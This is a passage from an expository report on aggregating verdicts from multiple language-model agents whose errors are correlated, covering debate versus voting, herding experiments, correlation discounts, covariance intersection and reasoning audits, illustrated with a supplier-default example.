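Language models can give different answers to the same question, so one changed verdict is weak evidence of influence. Suppose agent 5 predicts default in 45 of 50 runs with the original summary and in 10 of 50 with the altered one. The difference is 70 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 56 to 84, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But these runs concern only one supplier, and agent 5 may rely less on the summary when it has other material. A manager can get a more general estimate by repeating the test on a range of past suppliers.

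Another option is to run several separate copies of the whole team. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran several independent online markets where people could see which songs earlier visitors had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market was only weakly related to its popularity in another. Likewise, if every copy of a team is unanimous but the copies reach different verdicts, the members are probably following one another, because a shared source would push every copy towards the same verdict.

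People remember their earlier answers, so an experimenter can't simply test the same people again, but can randomly assign different people to each condition. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned prior ratings to items on a social news site, so the items' quality can't explain differences in how later users rated them. A positive prior rating made later users 32% more likely to rate an item positively, and users tended to correct negative ones.

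All these tests require some control over the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation loses that control when its agents deal with other organisations' agents. A company that buys its verdicts from an outside service can't cut the service's internal channels, but it can still submit the same case twice with one document changed.

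### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

Developers often have several language-model agents read one another's answers and revise their own before they vote. To find out how much the discussion contributes, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared votes taken before and after it. They used teams of five agents running on one small open model and tested them on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table shows average accuracy, with the best of three forms of debate in each case:

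| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers, without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 71.6% | 67.6% |

Voting accounted for the improvement over a single agent, and debate reduced it. The largest loss was in arithmetic, where the Qwen team's first answers gave the right result 99% of the time. This fell to 76% after two rounds in which every agent saw all the answers, and to 67% after five.

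Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief is like an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, then adds a ball of the matching colour for each of the team's answers. If all five agents start with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, an average of 3.5 answers will be right. Each agent therefore adds, on average, 3.5 right balls and 1.5 wrong ones, which brings its urn to 10.5 right balls out of 15, still 70%. The share of right balls is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Any one debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average the agents' accuracy stays the same.

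But debate can make the vote worse, because it makes the agents' mistakes less independent. For example, if all five agents adopted one member's answer, their vote would be no more accurate than that member alone.

The theorem assumes that agents count one another's answers without being able to tell good ones from bad. If the reasons for a right answer persuade people or models more often than the reasons for a wrong one, debate should help. To estimate the possible gain, Choi and colleagues prevented agents from abandoning a right answer. After five rounds, the Qwen team's average accuracy was 82.9%, well above the vote without debate. Nobody could use this method in practice, since it requires knowing the right answers. Two practical versions encouraged agents to stay with the majority or move towards it. After two rounds, these versions reached about 76.3%, better than ordinary debate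 but no better than the vote without debate.

Debate did improve accuracy on some tasks. On questions about common sense, two rounds of debate raised the Qwen team's score from 83.0% to 85.7%. On medical questions, the team did best when its members had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scoring 84.2% after debate and 82.4% without it. The difference was only about five questions out of 272, but all six versions in which the agents directly read one another's answers beat the vote. The three versions in which a central agent combined the answers did not. On school mathematics problems, debate among agents with different roles had no such advantage.

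These agents all ran on the same model and saw the same question, so they had few facts to exchange. Discussion can help more when agents hold different evidence and share it. In the cascade model, an endless series of agents that share only their verdicts is right 75.3% of the time, while five agents that pool their evidence are right 83.7% of the time. The models in the study were also small by current standards. A stronger model may be better at recognising a good argument, although a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern on the two question sets Choi and colleagues gave it.

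### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reports on an experiment in which influence was the only possible source of agreement. The researchers first described the experiment in a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options, chosen at random. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current choices of all the others, and asked it to choose again. The prompt did not ask agents to agree or to follow the majority, and neither option was better.

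In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations. Those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nearly every model, one formula described the probability that an agent would choose the first option:

P = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

Here *m* is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2. With a *β* of 1, an agent then picks the majority option 59.9% of the time, slightly less than the 60% needed to maintain the majority. With a *β* of 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. Physicists use the same formula for atoms that align in a magnet.

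A larger group needs a stronger majority force to reach complete agreement, about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, though, the force weakened as the group grew, which limits how large a group can agree within a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally had higher limits, so better agents are not necessarily less likely to follow one another.

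A minority of AI agents can also change the outcome for the whole group, as in work described in *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread.

When 1,000 such agents all choose the same option, their agreement is no evidence that the option is better. But the experiment doesn't show that the same agents would give up a conclusion they had good evidence for. As Öz points out, it had no correct answer, memory or reward. The agents had nothing to go on except the others' choices, so they lost nothing by following the majority. To test whether they would also follow a majority that was wrong, researchers would have to give each agent evidence about a question with a known answer, then vary how many of the others appear to disagree.

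## Combining reports that are not independent

After tracing sources, measuring shared errors and testing for influence, the manager still needs to combine five verdicts on the supplier into one probability. Bara suggests choosing the method by what the manager knows. If the reports are independent, each can count in full. If the manager knows how they depend on one another, a model of that dependence gives the right weight for each. If the manager only suspects dependence, a cautious rule is safer.

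### Working from a known graph

With a complete provenance graph, the manager can first remove copies. If agent 5 repeats whatever agent 1's summary concludes, its report adds nothing to agent 1's. Then, for each source, the manager can work out how likely its readers' reports would be if the supplier will default and how likely they would be if it won't, allowing for the chance that the source itself is wrong. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio for each source, and the manager can multiply the ratios for separate sources.

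In an earlier example, the credit report was right for 80% of suppliers and each agent read it correctly five times in six. On those figures, agents 1, 2 and 3 all predict default with probability

0.8 × (5/6)³ + 0.2 × (1/6)³ ≈ 46.4%

if the supplier will default, and 11.9% if it won't. Their joint likelihood ratio is therefore 3.88. Agent 4, which used the bank data, multiplies this by 7/3. The resulting odds of 9.1 correspond to a 90.1% probability of default.

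The manager may also be able to check the source. If the credit report turns out to describe another firm, agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 provide no evidence about this supplier. Only agent 4's report is left, and the probability drops to 70%.

Usually the graph shows that agents share a source but not how reliable the source is or how well they read it. The simplest fallback is to treat all the reports that derive from one source as a single report. The four that derive from the credit report then count as one and agent 4's counts as another, so the odds are (7/3)² and the probability is 84.5%. This is lower than 90.1% because it ignores the agreement among the three readers. If all three agree, they have probably read the credit report correctly, and a correctly read credit report is right more often (80%) than a single agent (70%).

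### Discounting each group of reports

A company that has tested its agents on past suppliers can do better than treating them as copies. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes sorting reports into groups that share an origin, such as the same author or the same chain of documents, and discounting each group separately. In a group of *m* reports whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, each report counts for

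1/(1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

of an independent one. Multiplying this by *m* gives the effective number of agents, as derived earlier. To apply the discount to odds, raise each report's likelihood ratio to that power.

Suppose the correlation measured in the tests is 0.7 among agents 1, 2, 3 and 5. This is higher than the 0.34 implied by the previous example, and could be because the agents ran on one model and misread the report in the same way. Each of these four agents' reports then counts as 1/3.1, or 0.32, of an independent report, and together they count as 1.29. Adding agent 4 gives 2.29 effective reports. The odds of default are (7/3) to the power 2.29, or 6.96, which gives a probability of 87.4%.

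| Treatment of the five reports | Effective reports | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| All independent (naive aggregation) | 5 | 98.6% |
| Credit-report group discounted at ρ = 0.7 | 2.29 | 87.4% |
| Credit-report group treated as copies | 2 | 84.5% |

The 87.4% is an approximation, because the discount is exact only in Bara's Gaussian model of numerical estimates. The supplier verdicts are yes-or-no answers, and for those the right figure depends on how the correlation arises. Three different mechanisms can each produce agents that are right 70% of the time with a correlation of 0.7:

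- **Occasional copying.** On 70% of suppliers all the agents give one shared verdict, and on the rest they judge independently.
- **A shared report.** The report is right for 73% of suppliers, and each agent reads it correctly 93% of the time.
- **Varying difficulty.** The chance of an error varies from supplier to supplier according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

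Survey statisticians use the third model, called the *beta-binomial*, for people sampled in clusters. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) applies it to qualitative research, where several observations may come from one interview. The table shows the probability of default when every agent in the group predicts it and agent 4 independently agrees:

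| Source of the correlation | 4 agents in the group | 100 agents in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional copying | 86.1% | 84.5% |
| A shared report | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Varying difficulty | 87.7% | 92.6% |
| Discount formula | 87.4% | 88.6% |

For four agents, the formula is within about one and a half percentage points of all three models, so "about 87%" is a fair summary. For a hundred agents, the models differ by eight points, and knowing the correlation between pairs isn't enough to tell which one is right.

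The discount also assumes that the groups are independent. If agent 4 runs on the same model as the rest, its errors may correlate with theirs too. With a correlation of 0.3 between agent 4 and each of the others, the same Gaussian model gives 1.72 effective reports and a probability of 81.1%. So the 84.5% from treating the four reports as copies isn't a safe minimum, because it counts agent 4's report as fully independent.

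Wu developed the discount for a system that reads many records about a case and identifies the reasons for its outcome. The running system still uses weights that people set by hand. Wu has not estimated ρ for the system or tested the grouping, and does not claim that the formula is exact. The reasons for using the formula are therefore theoretical, apart from Bara's tests of the related formula on revenue memos.

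### Counting agents that raise no alarm

Wu identifies another mistake in systems that act when the number of warnings reaches a threshold, which is that they ignore the agents that raised no warning. If every agent examined the question, those agents provide evidence too. In Wu's example, the problem has a 20% starting probability, and each agent warns of it 90% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't. A system with a threshold of two warnings would act whether they came from three agents or six. But the probability that the problem exists is 39% with two warnings from three agents and about 0.1% with two from six, because four of the six raised no warning.

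The discount should therefore apply to silence as well as to warnings. If four agents read the same reassuring credit report and raise no alarm, their silence shouldn't count as four separate reasons to trust the supplier. Silence from an agent that never looked at the supplier is no evidence at all.

### Weights from a full table of correlations

A company with enough test data could calculate the best weight for each agent from the full table of correlations. But when correlations are high, small errors in measuring them change the weights a great deal. For example, if two agents estimate revenue with error variances of 1 and 1.44, and their errors correlate at 0.8, the best combination gives the second agent a weight of 8%. At a correlation of 0.9, that weight becomes −29%, so a higher estimate from the second agent lowers the combined estimate.

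This may explain why weights of this kind helped on one of Kohli's datasets and hurt on another, while the more stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one. Using a single average correlation for each group is cruder but leaves less room for such errors.

### Combining estimates with an unknown correlation

In 1997 the engineers Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a rule for combining numerical estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. It is called *covariance intersection*. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the combined variance *v* and estimate *x* are

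1/*v* = ω/*v*₁ + (1 − ω)/*v*₂

*x* = *v* × (ω*x*₁/*v*₁ + (1 − ω)*x*₂/*v*₂).

The user chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, to minimize the combined uncertainty. The formulas for independent estimates are the same without the weights, so they add the two precisions in full. Covariance intersection averages the precisions instead, because ω and 1 − ω sum to 1.

Two independent estimates that each have a variance of 4 combine to a variance of 2, because their inverse variances add (1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2). Covariance intersection keeps the variance at 4. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the plain average of the two estimates has a variance of 2(1 + ρ), which is 2 if the errors are uncorrelated, 3 if they correlate at 0.5 and 4 if they are identical. Of these values, only 4 is safe for every possible correlation. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the gap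 between 2 and 4 as the extra variance that comes from not knowing the correlation, and therefore as a reason to measure it.

For a single quantity, the rule amounts to keeping the more precise estimate. It is more useful when agents estimate several quantities and are good at different ones. Suppose the company wants the supplier's net worth, which is its assets minus its debts. Agent A's errors have a variance of 1 for assets and 9 for debts, agent B's have a variance of 9 for assets and 1 for debts, and each agent's error for assets is unrelated to its error for debts. Each agent's figure for net worth then has a variance of 10. Covariance intersection with ω = 1/2 gives both assets and debts a variance of 1.8, so net worth has a variance of at most 3.6, however A's errors relate to B's. Taking assets from A and debts from B could give a variance as high as 4. If the agents were known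 to be independent, the best combination would have a variance of 1.8.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends the rule for combining estimates from separate tracking systems, because it never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate, however correlated the errors are. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), robots use it to share estimates of where obstacles are. The errors in these estimates may be correlated because the robots start from the same assumptions, observe the same objects and relay one another's data. The rule's guarantee holds only if each robot states its own uncertainty correctly or overstates it. An overconfident language-model agent would make the combined estimate overconfident too.

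A similar rule for yes-or-no reports raises the likelihood ratios to powers that add up to 1, then multiplies them. For the five supplier agents, this gives odds of 7/3 and a probability of 70%, as if only one agent had reported. But here the rule does not guarantee against overconfidence. Two agents that are each right 70% of the time might both say "default" for as few as 40% of defaulting suppliers and as many as 30% of sound ones. Their agreement would then justify only 57% confidence, less than a single agent's report would. As described earlier, unanimity can be a sign of a hidden cause.

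### Using partial knowledge of the overlap

A manager often knows something about the correlation without knowing its exact value, and even a rough limit helps. If the two estimates with a variance of 4 have a correlation of at most 0.5, their average has a variance of at most 3. Knowing the sources of error can also help. If 3 of each estimate's 4 units of variance come from the agent's own reading error, which is independent of the other agent's, and only 1 might come from a shared source, the average has a variance of at most 3/2 + 1 = 2.5.

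*Overlapping Covariance Intersection* (Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, 2026) extends the method to cases where several agents each know part of the overall pattern of correlations. Its example is a group of vehicles that estimate their positions partly by measuring their distance from one another. Each vehicle's estimate depends on its neighbours' estimates, which depend on their own neighbours' estimates. Tracking every correlation in a large network isn't feasible, but each vehicle can keep a bound on the joint errors of itself and its immediate neighbours. The bounds that vehicles exchange overlap, because two vehicles may both have information about a third.

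Each limit rules out some patterns of error. The method searches for a single limit that covers all the remaining patterns, then chooses the combination of estimates with the smallest worst-case error. A standard type of optimisation program can solve this fast enough for use on a moving vehicle. The search covers only one convenient family of limits, so it may miss a slightly better answer.

In a small numerical example, the method guaranteed a variance of 0.92, compared with 4.83 for an older method that separates independent errors from possibly shared ones. Pedroso and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the older method used less information, but it does show how much the extra information can help. Bara suggests that provenance records could provide such information for AI agents, for instance by showing that two reports share one document but not another.

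### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Applying the discount requires a measured correlation, which in turn requires a set of questions with known answers. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method needs only the agents' reports on many questions. It starts with the majority's answers as a provisional answer key and uses that key to estimate how often each agent gives one answer when another is correct. It then recalculates the key, giving more weight to the agents that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

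This works well if the agents err independently, because accurate agents agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. But in the earlier credit report example, the method treated the credit report as the truth and overrated the agents that read it. It also underrates an agent with separate evidence. Suppose four agents read that credit report, a fifth uses bank data, and each of the five is right 70% of the time. Given enough data, the method would estimate the accuracy of each of the four readers at 83% and the fifth agent's at 62%.

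The method's error is largest when the independent agent disagrees with the others. If the four readers predict default and the fifth agent doesn't, the method gives a 99.7% probability of default, but the correct figure is 63%. The method treats the fifth agent as the least reliable, even though it is the only one that could reveal an error in the credit report. Real panels are less extreme. The method scored below a simple majority vote on one of Kohli's datasets but raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on another.

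*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores that language-model judges give to answers, and tries to separate each answer's true quality from the errors the judges share. It assumes that each score reflects both true quality and *confounders*, other features that influence several judges, such as length or style. Suppose every judge gives long answers a bonus of about two points. A short answer that deserves 8 gets 8, and a long one that deserves 7 gets about 9. Averaging more judges reduces their individual noise but leaves the bonus, so a larger panel chooses the worse answer more reliably.

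However, judges usually differ in how much they reward length, and this leaves a pattern in the scores. Those that reward it most will score long answers higher than the other judges do, and short answers lower. *From Many Voices to One*, an earlier version of the work, describes how the method uses such patterns. The method first separates links between particular judges from the few hidden factors that affect many of them, and then separates quality from the other factors.

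Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 12 public benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 judges, and compared it with majority voting, averaging and two existing methods that need no answer key. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%. The judges were small models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may have different biases. The method also shows which visible features, such as length, are associated with each hidden factor, which can help a developer find out what the judges share.

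Zhao and colleagues prove that the method can recover the hidden factors if the scores fit its assumptions. Chang and Zhang's theorem implies that the scores alone can't confirm that the factor labelled "quality" is quality. If all the judges believe the same falsehood and reward it as much as truth, there may be no pattern to separate the two. Kohli did not test this method, but expects such methods to face the same limits as other ways of weighting votes, since the most similar judges in the panel came from different companies.

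### Asking agents to predict one another

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy asked people to answer a question and to predict how others would answer it. They then chose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% of a group say yes and predict that 75% of people will agree with them. The other 35% know the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know how common the mistake is, so they predict that 70% will say yes. On average, the group predicts that about 73% will say yes and 27% will say no. "No" gets 35% of the votes, more than predicted, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

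The method works because people who know the right answer can often predict the wrong answer others will give, while people who are wrong rarely expect others to give the right one. On questions about subjects such as state capitals, general knowledge and skin lesions, it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The theory assumes a large group whose members reason well and agree on how people would vote if each answer were true.

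Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use predictions in a similar way for numerical estimates. When everyone has seen the same report, averaging their estimates gives it too much weight, because it affects every estimate while each person's private evidence affects only one. People's predictions of others' estimates depend even more on the shared report, because it is the evidence they know the others have seen. The gap between the average estimate and the average prediction therefore shows which way the shared report has pulled the group.

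Consider a supplier whose revenue is really 520. A report that every agent has read puts it at 480. The agents also have private evidence that averages 520, and they give the two equal weight, so their average estimate is 500. More agents of the same kind would not change that. Each agent expects the others' private evidence to match its own estimate, so its prediction is halfway between 480 and its estimate. The predictions average 490. *Pivoting* moves the answer away from the average prediction:

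adjusted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction) = 500 + 10 = 510.

This removes half of the error. If the manager knew that the agents gave their private evidence half the weight, doubling the adjustment would give the correct 520. In Palley and Soll's experiments, pivoting outperformed simple averaging.

Both methods work only if some agents have evidence that the shared source lacks. If all five supplier agents had relied on one faulty credit report, they would all predict default and expect the others to do the same, and no answer would be surprisingly popular. Pivoting also fails if each agent assumes that the others will give the same answer it does, because the average prediction then equals the average estimate and the adjustment is zero. Copies of one language model might make this assumption, so a company should test the methods on questions with known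 answers before relying on them.

### Auditing the reasoning instead of counting votes

When agents give reasons, a manager can examine where their reasoning differs instead of counting how many reached each answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentAuditor, which does this for teams of language-model agents.

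The system divides each agent's explanation into steps and merges steps that have similar meanings. This produces a tree in which agents share a path where their reasoning is alike and branch where it differs, so ten agents that repeat one argument take up a single branch. At each fork, a language model used as an auditor is given the steps that led there and the next few steps on each branch. It checks their facts, arithmetic, logic and assumptions, and chooses the better-supported branch. In one example, comparing the branches showed that several agents had mixed up quantities from pizzas of different sizes and that another had added a person whom the question never mentioned.

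Auditors may also choose the branch that more agents support, even when its argument is weaker. Yang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on forks where one branch led to a right answer and another to a wrong one, and varied how many agents supported each.

They tested the system with four existing ways of organising a team and four sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. On average it was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The results on school mathematics problems show where the improvement came from:

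| Method | Correct when the majority was right | Correct when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| A model judges the full answers | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| A model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The auditor recovered about two thirds of the right answers that a vote would have rejected, and overturned about 3% of right majorities. At these rates, auditing is more accurate than voting if the minority is right in more than one case for every 24 in which the majority is right. The gain may be small when the agents are already strong. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the accuracy of one type of team rose only from 93.6% to 94.1%. Auditing used about 45% less text than a judge that read all the answers in full.

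Yang and colleagues point out that the system can't help when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning, because there is no better branch to choose. In the supplier case, it would probably fail to notice that a credit report was about the wrong firm, since every agent that relied on the report could reason correctly from it.

### The cost of discounting too much

Counting every group of similar agents as one is also a mistake, because their errors may be independent. Suppose the five supplier agents had used five separate sources and erred independently, but the manager assumed a correlation of 0.7 among all of them. The manager would calculate a 75.3% probability of default, when the evidence justifies 98.6%. A company that replaces suppliers at 80% would then keep one that is almost certain to default. Grouping reports by similar wording can lead to this error. In Bara's test, it merged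 most of the similarly worded pairs that came from different memos.

The manager can also go wrong by applying a correct average correlation to every agent. In the actual supplier case, the correlation is 0.7 for six of the ten pairs of agents and zero for the four pairs that include agent 4, so the average is 0.42. Discounting all five reports at 0.42 gives 1.87 effective reports and a probability of 82.9%. This is lower than the 84.5% from treating the four credit-report agents as exact copies, because the average also discounts agent 4's report for a dependence it doesn't have. Wu therefore discounts each group separately.

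Even reports that share a source can be worth keeping. If Bara's 32 reports on one revenue memo had independent reading errors, keeping only one would lose 65% of the available precision. With the correlation Bara measured between reading errors, the loss would be only 18%. How much a manager can safely discard depends on whether the readers make the same mistakes, as well as on whether they read the same document.

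Covariance intersection is the most cautious of these methods, and it can overstate uncertainty more as the number of agents grows. The average of ten independent estimates, each with a variance of 4, has a variance of 0.4, but covariance intersection still gives 4, so its interval is more than three times as wide as necessary. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example in which the method's stated uncertainty is far above the true error. It proposes choosing the best estimate for the worst possible correlation instead, which gave a tighter result in that example.

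A manager who can't settle on one value of ρ can calculate the answer for several. For the five supplier agents, with agent 4 independent of the rest, the results are:

| Correlation among the four credit-report agents | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% |
| 0.2 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% |
| 0.7 | 87.4% |
| 0.9 | 85.4% |
| 1 | 84.5% |

A company that would replace the supplier at 80% can act without measuring this correlation further, but one that requires 90% needs to know whether the correlation is above or below about 0.5. In both cases, agent 4's report matters more than refining the discount, because without it, if the credit report were wrong, the combined estimate would repeat the error however well the discount was chosen.

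## Obtaining independent evidence and checking the result

After discounting, the probability that the supplier will default is 87.4%. A company that drops suppliers only at 90% needs more evidence. If a sixth agent read the same credit report and agreed, the discounted probability would rise only to 87.7%. An equally accurate agent that shared nothing with the others would raise it from 87.4% to 94.2% by agreeing, or lower it to 74.9% by disagreeing.

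### What each kind of evidence removes

| Next piece of evidence | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A new source, read by the same model | Errors in the old source | The model's reading habits and training, the instructions, a common origin of both sources |
| A different model, given the same source | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Errors in the source, overlapping training data, the instructions |
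| A different method | Mistakes peculiar to one way of reasoning | The source and the wording of the question, if they stay the same |
| A person who works alone | The model's training and instructions | The source, and misconceptions that people and models share |
| A measurement | Whatever the agents read or believed | Faults in the instrument, or measuring the wrong thing |
| A machine-checked proof | Mistakes in the agents' reasoning | A wrong statement or wrong assumptions |

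A source counts as new only if it has a separate origin. Reading further down the same search results may not help. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested two models on 100 questions after giving them a wrong hint. Raising the number of search results from five to 20 returned more of the right documents, but the models opened them no more often, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval, −5 to 6). For the database task described earlier, He and Yu combine the monitoring service with network traffic records and the database's own status report, so a fault in the service doesn't affect the other two.

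A different model helps most where the first one is weak. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested models on finding answers in collections of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to find the right document in 21.4% of its answers, compared with 4.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose more common failure was misreading the right page. Developers' names are a poor guide to such differences. Choosing one judge per model family didn't make Kohli's panel more independent, and Tieman and Markou recommend comparing how the models behave.

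An independent check must differ in more than its tools. Ron and colleagues found programs that failed exactly the same tests even though different coding tools had written them. The wording of a task can also mislead very different judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident mistakes by a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Three language models that applied the same written criteria repeated those mistakes in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these mistakes may be matters of opinion, since the human raters were unanimous on only 17 of the 84 items.

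A direct check doesn't rely on the agents' reading or reasoning. An engineer can count the queries running on a database, and the company can find out whether the supplier made last week's payment. A measurement can still mislead if the decision depends on something else, as when a late payment is taken for a default.

In mathematics and software, the direct check can be a machine-checked proof. A small program verifies that every step follows from the stated assumptions, so a mistake in the reasoning can't pass, however many agents believe it. But the agents may have proved the wrong statement, so someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. For example, a proof that software calculates late fees as its specification requires doesn't show that the specification matches the contract. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same problem for panels of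 models that test software, because even a large panel judges the program against a specification it did not write.

### Changing the source or changing the model

Which change helps more depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose, as before, that credit reports are right for 80% of suppliers and a reader interprets them correctly five times in six. Suppose also that copies of one model always misread a supplier's documents together, even when the documents differ. The table shows the probability of default when two agents predict it, starting from 50%. The right-hand column swaps the two accuracies, so each agent is still right 70% of the time:

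| Second agent | Reports right 80%, readers right 83% | Reports right 83%, readers right 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same report | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| New model, same report | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Same model, new report | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| New model, new report | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Changing the less reliable part helps more, and changing both gives the full benefit of independence. If copies of a model misread different documents in unrelated ways, as they roughly did in Bara's revenue experiment, changing only the report would also give 84.5%.

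In He and Yu's simulation, described earlier, separate evidence prevented far more harmful approvals than new model labels did. It also raised the reviewers' disagreement rate from about 26% to 91%, which would alert an operator to the fault. But the simulation left out faults in the models themselves, so it can't show which change helps real models more.

A test with real models gave the opposite result. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) predicted that failures would become less similar after changing the evidence path than after changing the endpoint, meaning a model and the service that runs it. In both confirmation tests, changing the endpoint reduced similarity more, by 0.46 and 0.15 on the study's scale, and neither interval included zero.

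Future Shock, a website that tracks AI progress, published this working paper on its own site in August 2026. The public files contain summaries of the results but not the individual model answers, so outsiders can't repeat the whole analysis. The tests covered a fixed set of endpoints. Each swap changed several things at once, so the improvement may not come from the model alone. Zinner says the study does not establish a rule for deploying models. The study is good evidence that a new source doesn't always help more, but weak evidence that a new model usually helps more.

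Zinner also found that severely conflicting instructions made joint failures about 4.3 times as common. Changing models or sources doesn't remove this shared cause, so a company that changes both should also check the instructions.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, varied models and information separately. Groups of three models forecast 202 events, then saw one another's forecasts and reasons and revised their own. The groups contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one of them. The table shows log loss, a penalty that is lower for better forecasts:

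| Group | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| One model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| One model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Only the mixed groups improved, by about 4%, and only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017). It would not have been significant if Schneider and Schramm had applied the usual correction for four comparisons. The extra information didn't measurably improve the first forecasts, so the experiment can't show how much a useful new source would add. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reviews other research in which giving each agent its own part of the evidence reduced herding.

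A company can settle the question for its own agents by testing four arrangements on past suppliers: one model or several, each with shared or separate evidence. He and Yu designed their 120 tasks for this comparison. When the test is meant to change only the model, the documents must stay fixed, because a new model may also search differently. In *AgentFugue* (2026), adding a different model to a team led the team to explore new lines of search.

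### When mixed panels succeed

The strongest results for mixed panels come from problems with many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solve problems separately, then took the most common answer. On 30 competition mathematics problems, this panel scored 70.0%, while a vote among 32 answers from one model scored 43.3%. Stronger members could explain part of the gap, but when Liu matched panels for size and average accuracy, distinct models still beat repeated answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points.

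The errors were far from independent. Their average correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula used earlier, four models with a correlation of 0.47 count as about 1.7 independent ones. The panel could still do well because models that failed on the same problem often gave different wrong answers, so the votes against the right answer were split.

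Liu's model of the panel shows how much this matters. If a model that is wrong picks the most popular wrong answer with probability *s*, then

chance that all *M* models agree on that wrong answer = *s*^*M* × chance that all *M* are wrong.

Suppose four models all fail on the same 20% of questions, and each failing model independently gives the most popular wrong answer with probability *s*. If *s* is 0.6, all four give that answer on 2.6% of questions. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the figure rises to 20%. A company might therefore learn more by asking its agents how much debt the supplier must repay next year than by asking only whether it will default.

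On 500 competition problems, the four models gave the same answer to 85%, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On graduate-level science questions, only 76.9% of their unanimous answers were right. Some of the shared science mistakes occurred because every model applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the standard textbook unit when the question required another.

Other studies found that mixed panels rarely beat their best member. Kim tested every combination of three models from large pools. The majority was right more often than the best of the three in 9.95% of combinations on a general knowledge test, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61% on questions that required combining several documents. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong,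 they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

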